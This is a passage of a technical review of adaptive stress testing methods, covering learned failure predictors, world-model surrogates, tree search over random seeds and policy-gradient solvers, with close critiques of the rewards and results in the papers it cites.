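Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used human labels to train a network to recognise dangerous situations. Their system under test was a neural network that drove a car on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 other vehicles. At each step, the solver chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest vehicles, giving 390,625 possible combinations. Du and Driggs-Campbell had no probability model for these manoeuvres and dropped the likelihood term, so their search looks for failures with many dangerous moments rather than the most likely failure.

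People labelled individual moments from simulated runs as dangerous or safe. The classifier is a Bayesian neural network, whose output varies each time it processes the same input, and the spread of the outputs shows how uncertain it is. At every step before the run ends, the reward is

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the predicted probability of danger, and $h$ is a hand-made measure based on the gap to the vehicle ahead. The formula is meant to rely on $h$ when the classifier is unsure. But a number between zero and one can have a variance of at most a quarter, so the classifier always keeps at least three quarters of the weight, however uncertain it is. The printed formula also gives a higher reward for a larger gap, which cannot be the intention.

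Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this with a reward based on $h$ alone. They judged the failures by the share of time steps that were unsafe under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which were not used in training. The median share rose from 21 to 32 percent in one of the two starting situations, and the share also rose in the other.

Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried a measure that needs no human labels. The driving network assigns an expected total reward to each possible manoeuvre, and the measure is the gap between the highest value and the average. A large gap means that picking a manoeuvre at random would be much worse than picking the best one. Using this measure raised the share of unsafe steps only slightly because, they explain, the gap does not reliably indicate danger. A car at a safe distance behind another, with vehicles on both sides, has only one good option, so the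 gap is large although nothing is wrong. When a crash is unavoidable, all the options are equally bad and the gap vanishes.

The experiment measures how dangerous the failing runs are but not how many runs the solver needed to find the first failure, so it gives little evidence that the classifier helps when failures are rare. The per-step rewards are positive, so a run earns more the longer it stays dangerous before failing.

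### Predictors trained on weaker agents

A classifier can learn without human labels if it has enough failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues got these failures from records of the tested agent's earlier training, when it failed far more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a run's starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. They then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

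The search found a first failure after a median of 5 runs for the simulated car and 33 for the standing humanoid. Random testing needed about 200 times as many runs for the car and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where it took about 76 minutes. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training needed a median of about 10,000 runs for the humanoid, and it found no failure for one of the five humanoid agents.

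The method assumes that the weaker agents fail in similar situations to the final agent. Suppose the chance of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the starting conditions $x$ and $h$ on the agent $\theta$. If a weaker agent fails 1,000 times as often, the network gets examples of difficult conditions 1,000 times as often and learns $g$ that much faster. It may estimate $h$ badly for the final agent, but this does not affect how it ranks the tests. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method has nothing to learn from if the final agent fails in entirely new ways.

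They have some evidence that their predictor did not focus on just one kind of failure. They also used it to estimate the total failure rate, by testing difficult conditions more often and correcting for this in the average. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. The estimate becomes erratic if the predictor fails to flag a large group of failures.

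In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the training records of three agents, which parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a simulated car from camera images, and repeated most of the recorded tests with the finished agents. They report that 2, 8 and 10 percent of the outcomes changed, respectively. These percentages are small because most tests passed both times. Of the recorded failures, their counts imply that about 60 percent now passed for the parking agent, 59 percent for the humanoid and 38 percent for the driving agent. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the same test can end differently when repeated, but a predictor trained on such records learns largely from failures that the finished agent no longer has.

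These predictors choose only the starting conditions. An AST solver, which also picks the disturbances during the run, could replace $f$ at the end of a run with a predictor's score for the state of the simulation. Errors in the predictor would waste simulations but could not change the ranking of the failing runs.

### Surrogates that imagine the run

A surrogate is a network that stands in for a compute-intensive simulation. Most surrogates for testing trained agents predict pass or fail directly from the starting conditions. Xu and colleagues' surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will observe and do next, and whether the run will end. For each candidate test, it generates several imagined runs. The test's score is the predicted chance of failure at each step, weighted by the chance that the run ends there and averaged over the imagined runs.

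They measured how well each surrogate ranks failures above passes with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is one for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. With outcomes from the finished agents, the results were:

| Agent | Random ranking | Best other surrogate | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
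| Driving from images | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

The world model's lead is clear for parking and driving, but chance could explain its lead for the humanoid. Predicting the whole run matters most for the driving agent, where stopping the prediction halfway cut the score on the original training records from 0.393 to 0.293. One world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, and the best results used ten. Once the models are trained, scoring 3,000 candidate tests takes about half a minute.

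In the search experiments, each method proposed 50 tests for the real simulator, and Xu and colleagues counted only failures not already in the training records. The best combination with the world model found an average of 14.5 new failures for parking, compared with 11.2 for the best rival surrogate and 0.5 for random testing. For the driving agent, it found 12.2, compared with 6.8.

Better predictions did not always produce a better search. For the driving agent, one search method, a genetic algorithm, mutated recorded failures and kept the versions that the surrogate scored highest. With the world model as the surrogate, it proposed 36.8 failing tests out of 50, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the training records, leaving 3.8 new ones. The same algorithm with a less accurate surrogate found 6.7 new failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate scores kept the search inside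 a known cluster of failures, while the other surrogate's errors allowed it to move outside. Ranking a fresh batch of random candidates avoided the problem.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses this kind of repetition by extending INDAGO, an earlier testing tool that searches with a pass-or-fail surrogate. The extension makes the diversity of the tests a second objective alongside the predicted chance of failure. Two quite different parking layouts can still expose the same mistake, so Xu and colleagues also compared how the failing runs unfolded.

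Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a surrogate trained on a different agent and correct it during testing. They draw most tests from states that the surrogate predicts will fail and a fixed share from ordinary random sampling. They retrain the surrogate on the results after every 5,000 tests. They tested a team of agents that chases prey, a team that must reach landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker. Over the course of 150,000 tests, average precision, a measure much like the one in the table above, rose from 0.08 to 0.16 for the chasing team, from 0.12 to 0.59 for the landmark team and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker.

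For smaller budgets, the method combines three fixed surrogates and adjusts only their weights. After 10,000 tests, this scored 0.54 for the landmark team, while retraining a single surrogate scored 0.21. But one of the three had been trained on the agent under test, and the method gave it nearly all the weight. The experiment shows that the method can pick out a good surrogate when it has one, but a tester with a new agent usually would not have one.

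The random share was essential. Without it, the proportion of failures that the walker's surrogate detected fell from 41 percent to 4 percent after 150,000 tests, because the surrogate was retrained only on states it already classified as dangerous. With a random share of 20 percent, it still detected 27 percent. Random sampling also ensures that the search eventually reaches every kind of failure, as Yang and colleagues point out, but this may take a long time. At a share of 20 percent, a failure that the surrogate misclassifies as safe takes five times as many runs to find as with random testing alone.

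## Tree search over random seeds

Researchers first used Monte Carlo tree search as the solver for AST. The method is best known from programs that play Go. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that researchers had found no efficient formula for judging an unfinished position in Go. Tree search instead estimates a position's value by finishing the game at random many times and averaging the results. It records the openings it has tried in a tree and returns more often to those with good scores. In AST, the root of the tree is the start of the simulation, and each branch is a choice for one time step.

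### Why a seed can replace a disturbance

In the version Lee and colleagues built for ACAS X, the solver chooses a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance from its own probability model. If the solver picks seeds uniformly, disturbances occur with the probabilities the model assigns them. The solver therefore doesn't need access to the model, or even to the number of random quantities in the simulator. It only needs to set the simulator's global seed, which is usually easy even when the simulator has many separate components.

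The drawback is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. Seed 500 may make a pedestrian hesitate and seed 501 may make the same pedestrian run, so the solver can't adjust a seed to get a slightly weaker version of a disturbance that worked. It can only repeat the old seed or draw another at random. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) describes a software package for AST that supports both seeds and direct choice of disturbances. Seeds suit simulators whose probability distributions can't be accessed, while choosing disturbances directly gives finer control.

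### One pass through the tree

Each node $s$ of the tree is a list of seeds and represents the state they lead to. The solver stores the number of visits $N(s)$ to each node. For each seed $x$ it has tried at that node, it also stores the number of tries $N(s,x)$ and the average total reward $Q(s,x)$ from that step to the end of the run.

A run starts at the root. At every node it reaches, the solver first checks whether it may draw a new seed. It may do so only if the number of seeds already tried there is below

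$$k\,N(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the programmer sets. This rule is called progressive widening. Without it, the solver would draw a new seed on every visit, because the supply is practically endless, and the tree would never grow past the first step.

If the rule doesn't allow a new seed, the solver repeats the old one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

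The first term favours seeds that have scored well. The second, the exploration bonus, favours seeds the solver has rarely tried. The constant $c$ scales this bonus.

When the run passes beyond the recorded tree, the solver adds one new node and finishes the run with uniformly random seeds (the rollout). It then works back up the path, updating the average of every seed it chose on the way down (back-propagation). Each pass is one complete run from the start, so replaying a promising beginning takes no more simulator calls than an ordinary run.

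Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5, $\alpha$ to 0.85 and $c$ to 100, and searched each two-aircraft encounter with 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. With these settings, the rule allows about 320 seeds at the root, or about six runs per seed. If the solver spread its runs evenly, the tree would be only three or four steps deep. Even if it returned to the same branch whenever the rule allowed, the tree would be only about 24 steps deep.

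At least half of a full-length run is therefore always random. The simulation advances one second per step, and two of the near-collisions the paper describes happened after 36 and 48 seconds. The solver could control how those encounters began, but how they ended depended on chance. The pilot model helps somewhat, because a simulated pilot who receives a warning follows a fixed vertical response after a delay.

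Progressive widening guarantees that the search approaches the best possible run as the number of runs grows without limit, but 2,000 runs are far too few to rely on that guarantee. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a narrower and deeper tree. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses the same algorithm to plan reliability tests, with $k = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which would allow 134 seeds at the root after 2,000 runs. It also fixes the seed for the solver's own random choices, so engineers can repeat a search exactly.

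### Why the solver stores the best run separately

The tree stores average scores, but the goal of AST is to find the single best run. Suppose ten runs begin with seed A. Nine find no failure and score −1,000 each, and one finds a failure and scores −40, so the average is −904. If ten runs that begin with seed B all find no failure and score −800 each, the selection formula ranks B higher, although only A has led to a failure. Averaging makes sense in a game, where a player can't count on the opponent's replies, but an AST solver can replay its one good run exactly.

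The tree also omits most of each run, because it gains only one node per run and the solver discards the remaining seeds of the rollout. The best run is likely to appear during a rollout, so Lee and colleagues keep the highest total reward seen so far and the full list of seeds that produced it. The solver returns this list at the end of the search.

### Tree search against direct Monte Carlo

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo, which draws every disturbance at random and keeps the best run. They gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop, because tree search spends some of its time maintaining the tree. Across 100 two-aircraft encounters, tree search found near-collisions in more encounters as the time budget increased to about 2,500 seconds, while direct Monte Carlo found none at any budget. In the main experiment, with 2,000 runs per encounter,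 tree search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters.

It is a little surprising that Monte Carlo found no near-collisions. The Federal Aviation Administration's rate for encounters from the same statistical model was 1 in 5,700, so 2,000 random runs for each of 100 encounters should produce about 35. Most near-collisions probably come from a few dangerous starting positions, none of which was among the 100. The tests also left out sensor noise and gave both aircraft a working ACAS X. If the starting positions are the explanation, tree search found its 18 near-collisions in encounters where ordinary flying almost never leads to one.

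The comparison can't separate the benefit of the tree from that of the distance reward. Direct Monte Carlo uses the miss distance only to pick its best run after the runs finish, while tree search uses it throughout the search. A simple search that repeatedly altered a few seeds of its best run and kept any improvement would have been a more informative baseline.

Some of the failures were useful to the designers. In tests with three aircraft, tree search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, using 1,000 runs per encounter. In several of these encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. This weakness arises because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The development team already knew about it and was working on it.

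### The flight management study

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied tree search to the trajectory predictor in a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The predictor converts a flight plan into a detailed path of straight segments and turns. For each turn, it reports the arc length, which should equal the turn's angle multiplied by its radius. A failure is a difference of more than 10 feet between the reported length and this product.

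The solver built flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. Each step of a run added one waypoint, at a random direction and distance from the last, along with a random wind. Running the predictor on every partial plan would have been too slow, so Moss and colleagues ran it once, on the finished plan, and gave the whole reward at the end:

$$R = \begin{cases} 100\,(\log p - d) & \text{when the finished plan causes a failure} \\ \log p - d & \text{when it does not} \\ 0 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

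Here $p$ is the probability density of the plan and $d$ is the miss distance, $100 \log(10/e)$, where $e$ is the largest arc-length error in feet. The miss distance is zero at the 10-foot threshold and becomes more negative as the error grows past it, so it also measures how severe a failure is.

Halfway through a rollout, the solver also inserts the seed with the best average so far instead of a random one. A seed fixes a waypoint's position relative to the previous waypoint, so a seed that places two waypoints very close together in one plan can do the same in another.

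They ran each method for 5,000 runs. One baseline was the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of plans, keeps the best ones, fits a new probability distribution to them and draws the next batch from it. They started it with waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart instead of the usual 50, which gave it a strong hint about where the failures were. They also sampled routes from the database of real procedures that the developers already used for tests.

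| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure | Average miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | none | 560 |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 | 407 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 626 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | −923 |

The 4,394 failures show how persistently tree search repeats a success, but they are weak evidence of how many different faults it found. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some differ only slightly. Many came from plans with two identical waypoints in a row. Moss's master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), adds that such duplicates cause a failure only with certain neighbouring waypoints. Tree search was also the only method to find failures with two waypoints close together but not identical. In one example they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles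 past its end.

There is less evidence that tree search finds the first failure sooner. Monte Carlo's five failures suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, random sampling has a 6 percent chance of finding a failure within 61 runs and a 12 percent chance within 128. Each method ran only once, so the difference could be due to luck. Moss and colleagues credit the inserted seed with speeding up the search, but they did not test tree search without it.

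The miss distance gave tree search little guidance. Until about run 500, tree search behaved much like Monte Carlo, and its non-failing runs had a similar spread of miss distances. After that, it mostly exploited failures it had already found. The researchers concluded that miss distance was a noisy indication of how close a plan was to failure.

### The factor of 100

Multiplying the reward by 100 makes a failure more attractive only if $\log p - d$ is positive. If it is negative, multiplying by 100 penalizes the failure heavily.

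The standard deviations for each waypoint are 45 degrees, 30 nautical miles, 39.5 degrees and 24.4 knots. From these, a plan with every value at its average has a log density of about −213 over 12 waypoints, and a typical random plan has one of about −237. For the typical plan, the rewards are:

| Arc-length error | Outcome | $\log p - d$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 feet | no failure | −637 | −637 |
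| 20 feet | failure | −168 | −16,800 |
| 1,000 feet | failure | 224 | 22,400 |

A failure with an error below about 107 feet therefore scores worse than almost any harmless plan, and the solver would learn to avoid it. This probably did little harm in this study, because the worst failure found by each of the three searches had a miss distance below −1,000. Moss and colleagues warn that the reward may not suit other problems. Adding a large constant for a failure, instead of multiplying, would remove the fault.

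The reward also weights severity far more heavily than likelihood. Doubling the error adds 69 points before the factor of 100, as much as making the plan $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times more probable. The solver therefore mainly searched for the largest error, and likelihood could affect the choice only between failures of nearly equal size.

### The ratio of logarithms

Moss and colleagues say that tree search also found likelier failures. They define relative likelihood as the average log-likelihood of a method's failures divided by that of Monte Carlo's failures, and say that a value above one means the method's failures are more likely. The log-likelihoods here are all negative, so a value above one means they are less likely. If Monte Carlo's failures averaged −237 and another method's averaged −474, the ratio would be 2, but the other method's failures would be about $10^{103}$ times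 less probable.

The published values are 13.1 for tree search and $4.5 \times 10^{-161}$ for the cross-entropy method, which can't have come from this formula. A graph in Moss's thesis shows log-likelihoods between about −700 and −200 for the failures of both methods. A ratio of 13.1 would then put Monte Carlo's average log-likelihood at −53 or higher, but no plan with 12 waypoints can exceed −213.

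The values do make sense as ratios of probabilities. Tree search's failures would then lie about 2.6 above Monte Carlo's on the log scale, and the cross-entropy method's about 369 below. The text would be right about the direction, but the evidence for an advantage over Monte Carlo is weak. The log densities of random plans have a standard deviation of about 5, and Monte Carlo's average is based on five failures. The cross-entropy result is much clearer, because that method had moved so far from ordinary flight plans that its failures were practically impossible under the original model.

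### Blind rollouts and leftover noise

Tree search is little more than Monte Carlo with a record of its runs until a failure or a distance reward separates good branches from bad ones. In the earlier eight-step example, about 32 of the root's 320 seeds would produce an unusual first disturbance. A rollout from any of them still has only a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the other seven unusual disturbances. With a flat end penalty, these seeds also score about 2.2 points worse on average than the rest, so the selection formula slightly disfavours them.

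A distance reward of 10 points per unusual disturbance would turn that into an advantage of 7.8 points, but the solver can use it only if $c$ suits the scale of the rewards. With $c$ at 100, a seed with six tries out of 2,000 has an exploration bonus of 113, and a seventh try lowers it by 8. The advantage therefore gives the seed about one extra run. Long runs make blind rollouts worse, and tree search failed on the long crosswalk scene described in the section on Go-Explore.

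Random seeds also leave small, pointless disturbances in the final run. At the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues found that tree search had difficulty bringing the sensor errors down to zero, even where they did nothing to cause the collision. The penalties for these errors add up over a horizon of 100 steps. The researchers recalculated the score of each final run as if there had been no sensor errors:

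| Crosswalk scene | Score of the final run | Score without sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres away | −131 | −71 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 metres away | −38 | −15 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 |

The second column is only a reference, because the car might have braked differently, and avoided the pedestrian, if its measurements had been exact.

The solver can hardly avoid this noise, because one seed sets all six of a pedestrian's numbers. Only about one seed in 4 million puts all six within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the solver would need such a seed at nearly every step. With two pedestrians, the same seed controls both, so the solver can't keep a useful movement by one while it redraws the other's. In its final run, the pedestrian whom the car did not hit still accelerated hard across the road.

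Corso and colleagues describe two ways to regain control over the disturbances. One replaces the continuous range with a few representative values, which the solver can choose and repeat deliberately. The other divides the range into regions. The tree search selects a region for each step, and a separate optimiser finds the best values inside it. The second method can remove much of the noise, but the optimiser needs extra simulations for every new node, so the programmer has to divide the available simulations between refining runs and growing the tree. A neural network that outputs the disturbances directly needs no seeds, and in the crosswalk scenario it found more probable collisions than tree search did.

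## Policy-gradient solvers

A policy-gradient solver chooses disturbances with a neural network. After each batch of runs, it adjusts the network so that disturbances followed by higher rewards become more likely. Koren and colleagues introduced this kind of solver to AST in the first crosswalk experiments. Their network receives each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs a mean for each of that pedestrian's six disturbances. The solver draws the disturbances from a normal distribution around these means. Training also adjusts the spread of this distribution, which is the same in every state.

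The policy determines which disturbances the solver tries, and the probability model determines the penalty for each one. A policy can try a sharp turn in every run even if the model gives that turn a probability of one in a million. The policy can also make small corrections to a disturbance, which random seeds don't allow.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the network and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability density it gives to disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The solver simulates $N$ runs with the current policy and then changes $\theta$ in the direction

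$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \hat A_t^{(n)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(x_t^{(n)} \mid s_t^{(n)}\big).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen disturbance more probable. The estimated advantage, $\hat A_t$, measures how much better the run went after that disturbance than the solver predicted. For one normally distributed disturbance with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative with respect to the mean is $(x_t-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If a pedestrian accelerated more than the mean, the update raises the mean acceleration when the run went better than predicted and lowers it when the run went worse. The formula contains no derivatives of the simulator, so the method also works when the simulator is a compiled program.

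The exact advantage is $A(s,x) = Q(s,x) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ and $Q(s,x)$ is the expected total reward after choosing disturbance $x$ in that state. Subtracting the baseline $V$ removes a lot of noise from the gradient estimate, and it leaves the gradient unchanged on average because $V$ does not depend on the disturbance. If two runs score −10,500 and −10,900 and there is no baseline, the solver makes the disturbances of both runs less probable because both scores are large and negative. With a baseline of −10,700, the advantages are +200 and −200, so the solver makes only the worse run's disturbances less probable.

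The solver has to estimate $V$, usually with a second network. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these estimates with the observed rewards:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each $\delta_t$ is the difference between the value predicted before a step and the reward for that step plus the value predicted after it. The setting $\lambda$ lies between zero and one. At zero, the estimate uses only the next step, so it has little noise but includes any error in $V$. At one, it is the whole remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in $V$ then cause no bias, but the estimate includes the luck of every later step.

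Schulman and colleagues point out that $\delta_t$ is a shaped reward of the kind Ng and colleagues studied, with $V$ as the potential. An accurate value network therefore rewards each step that brings a failure closer, much as a distance reward does, without a programmer having to define the distance. But the network can learn where failures are only from runs that fail or from a reward that already guides the search towards them.

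### Limits on the size of an update

The gradient is reliable only near the policy that produced the runs. A large change can ruin the policy, and the next batch then comes from the ruined version. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limit how far the policy can move. Their algorithm, TRPO, solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t\mid s_t)}\,\hat A_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)\big]\le\kappa.$$

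KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\kappa$ is the limit. An idealised version of the procedure is guaranteed never to make the policy worse. The practical version uses approximations that remove this guarantee, but it usually improves the policy steadily.

Koren and colleagues use TRPO with a step size of 0.1, which is presumably $\kappa$. If only one mean changes, it can move by at most about 0.45 of the policy's current standard deviation per update, so a policy with a narrow spread can move only a short distance at a time.

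Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is simpler to program. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write $\rho_t$ for the ratio of new to old probability and maximise

$$\mathbb E\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, making a good disturbance more than 20 percent more likely in one update, or a bad one more than 20 percent less likely, does not improve the objective further. Changes in the wrong direction still lower it by the full amount. The limit on gains lets the solver make several passes over the same batch of runs, so it needs fewer simulations.

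Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy was much worse than a random one.

### What remains when no run fails

Suppose that no run in a batch fails and that the reward has no distance term. Write $c_k = -\log p(x_k \mid s_k)$ for the likelihood cost of step $k$, and $\bar C_t$ for the average cost from step $t$ to the end. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at one and an accurate value network, the advantage is

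$$\hat A_t = \Big(-\alpha-\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}c_k\Big) - \big(-\alpha-\bar C_t\big) = \bar C_t-\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}c_k.$$

The end penalty $\alpha$ cancels, and the solver learns only to make its disturbances cheaper.

For one disturbance with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$ under the model, a normal policy has an expected cost, apart from a constant, of

$$\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

The cost is lowest when both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are zero. The policy therefore shifts towards producing a pedestrian who walks straight and a sensor that makes no errors. Its spread shrinks below that of the model, so it eventually explores less than random sampling. When the policy's spread is half the model's, a disturbance three model standard deviations above average is six policy standard deviations above it. Random sampling produces a disturbance at least that large about once in 740 draws, while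 this policy produces one about once in a billion.

TRPO makes full-sized updates even when the signal is weak. It approximates the objective as linear, so even tiny differences in likelihood push the update to the edge of the allowed region. At a KL-divergence limit of 0.1, one update can shrink the spread of all six disturbances by about 12 percent, and about six such updates halve it. PPO implementations often rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which also amplifies a weak signal.

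The solver can still succeed if it finds a failure before the policy contracts. In the earlier eight-step example, a policy that chooses the unusual disturbance half the time fails once in 256 runs. A failure in one of the first batches would have an advantage of nearly 100,000 and dominate the update. If the probability of choosing the disturbance has dropped to 30 percent, the policy fails only once in about 15,000 runs, and at 20 percent once in about 390,000. The chance of finding a failure therefore depends heavily on the policy's initial spread. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (Koren, 2021) reports test problems without a distance reward in which deep reinforcement learning found no failures.

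An entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, counteracts the contraction but doesn't direct the search toward failures. If the bonus has weight $w$, the best policy when no run fails is proportional to $p^{1/w}$, which for a normal model means a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w}\,\sigma_0$. With a weight of one, the best policy is the probability model itself, so the solver samples at random from the model. A weight of 0.01 lets the spread shrink to a tenth of the model's. A weight above one makes the policy wider than the model, but the solver must lower the weight after finding a failure, or the random disturbances will keep the failure's likelihood low.

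### The discount factor

The AST objective requires a discount factor of one, but Koren and colleagues use 0.99. Schulman and colleagues treat a lower discount factor as a way to reduce noise in the advantage estimates while adding some bias. A factor of 0.99 largely removes effects that appear more than about 100 steps later. Most crosswalk runs are no longer than that, so the setting is defensible.

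Discounting also makes the end penalty depend on the time left. A penalty of 10,000 counts as about 3,700 at the start of a 100-step run and almost in full near the end. The value network can learn this pattern if it receives the step number, but with only positions and speeds it cannot distinguish a car that has been stopped for one second from one that has been stopped for three. Misjudging the time left by one step changes the predicted penalty by 37 to 100 points, whereas an ordinary disturbance in these experiments carries a penalty of about 1.2. The end penalty then no longer cancels cleanly, and the remaining error can hide the differences in likelihood.

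A solver can train with a discount factor of 0.99 and still rank its finished runs by undiscounted score. This corrects the final choice among the failures it found, but the discount still influences where it searches.

### The crosswalk comparison with tree search

Koren and colleagues compared TRPO with tree search in three crosswalk scenes, counting calls to the simulator's step function. Both solvers received a distance reward with an end penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

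| Scene | Tree search calls, as printed | Tree search calls, per search | TRPO calls | Tree search score | TRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres away | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres away | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

They conclude that TRPO needs less than 1 percent of the calls that tree search needs, but in the printed figures for the second scene the share is 43 percent. The printed tree search figures are also averages over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 "to have confidence in the results", while the TRPO figures have no such multiplier. Without it, TRPO needed about 6 times fewer calls than tree search in the first scene and 16 times fewer in the third, while tree search needed 43 times fewer in the second.

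The counts also end at different points, the first collision for tree search and the policy's convergence for TRPO. Comparing complete searches would be more favorable to TRPO. Koren and colleagues give tree search 2,000 iterations and a horizon of 100 steps, which would allow only 200,000 calls if the 2,000 iterations covered the whole search. The solver probably ran 2,000 iterations before fixing each of the 100 steps, or up to 20 million calls in total. TRPO's 0.8 to 1 million calls would then be 20 to 25 times fewer. The experiment therefore supports an advantage for TRPO in producing a refined failure, but not in finding a first failure when failures are easy to reach.

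TRPO also had more information. Its network received the positions and velocities from the simulator, while tree search had only its list of seeds.

TRPO scored better in every scene, even after the researchers removed the penalty for sensor errors from the tree search scores. In the first scene, tree search had the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn hard towards the car, while TRPO found a smoother path. In the second, both found nearly the same collision. Six ordinary random disturbances add a penalty of about 1.2 per step, so the tree search score of −38 is roughly the penalty for 32 ordinary steps. TRPO's run had almost no randomness.

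However, a run with a better score in this experiment can be less probable. The penalty per step was $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, while the logarithm of a normal density falls by $M^2/2$. One disturbance at a distance of 10 lowers the score by 2.4, and ten disturbances at a distance of 1 lower it by 6.9. Under the normal model, the ten small disturbances are more than $10^{19}$ times as probable as the large one combined with nine average steps. The reward thus penalises many small disturbances more than one large one, and it especially penalises the small errors that tree search leaves at every step. In the two-pedestrian scene, TRPO had the pedestrian who was not hit change direction at the start and then hardly accelerate, a pattern that scores well under this reward. The scores alone do not show how much more probable TRPO's collisions were.

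### A recurrent solver for many starting conditions

The first TRPO solver needed access to the simulator's state and separate training for each starting condition. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both restrictions with a long short-term memory network. This type of recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as a summary of what has happened, and it can retain information over many steps.

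At each step, the network receives only the previous disturbance and the starting condition. As in tree search, the history of disturbances stands in for the hidden state. The solver draws a new starting condition for every training run, varying the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed (0 to 2 metres per second), the car's distance (26 to 44 metres) and the car's speed (8.3 to 14 metres per second).

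To compare solvers, Koren and Kochenderfer split each of the five ranges in half, giving 32 bins. They ran tree search, the earlier feed-forward network and a separate recurrent network from the centre of each bin. They trained the general recurrent network once on the whole space and tested it in two ways, from the same 32 centres and from starting conditions sampled throughout each bin, keeping the best result.

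| Solver | Bins with a collision | Average collision score | Best collision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.9 | −145.8 |
| Feed-forward network for each bin | 29 | −229.8 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network for each bin | 30 | −236.3 | −125.5 |
| General recurrent network, bin centres | 25 | −148.5 | −98.9 |
| General recurrent network, best start in each bin | 32 | −133.9 | −91.7 |

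The averages must exclude bins where a solver found no collision, because a single run without one would score below −100,000. This favours solvers that found no collision in the difficult bins. Tree search, for example, has a better average than the separate recurrent networks but found nine fewer collisions. The table would show the same averages if the recurrent networks had matched tree search's scores in the 21 bins where it found collisions and averaged −337 on their nine extra collisions.

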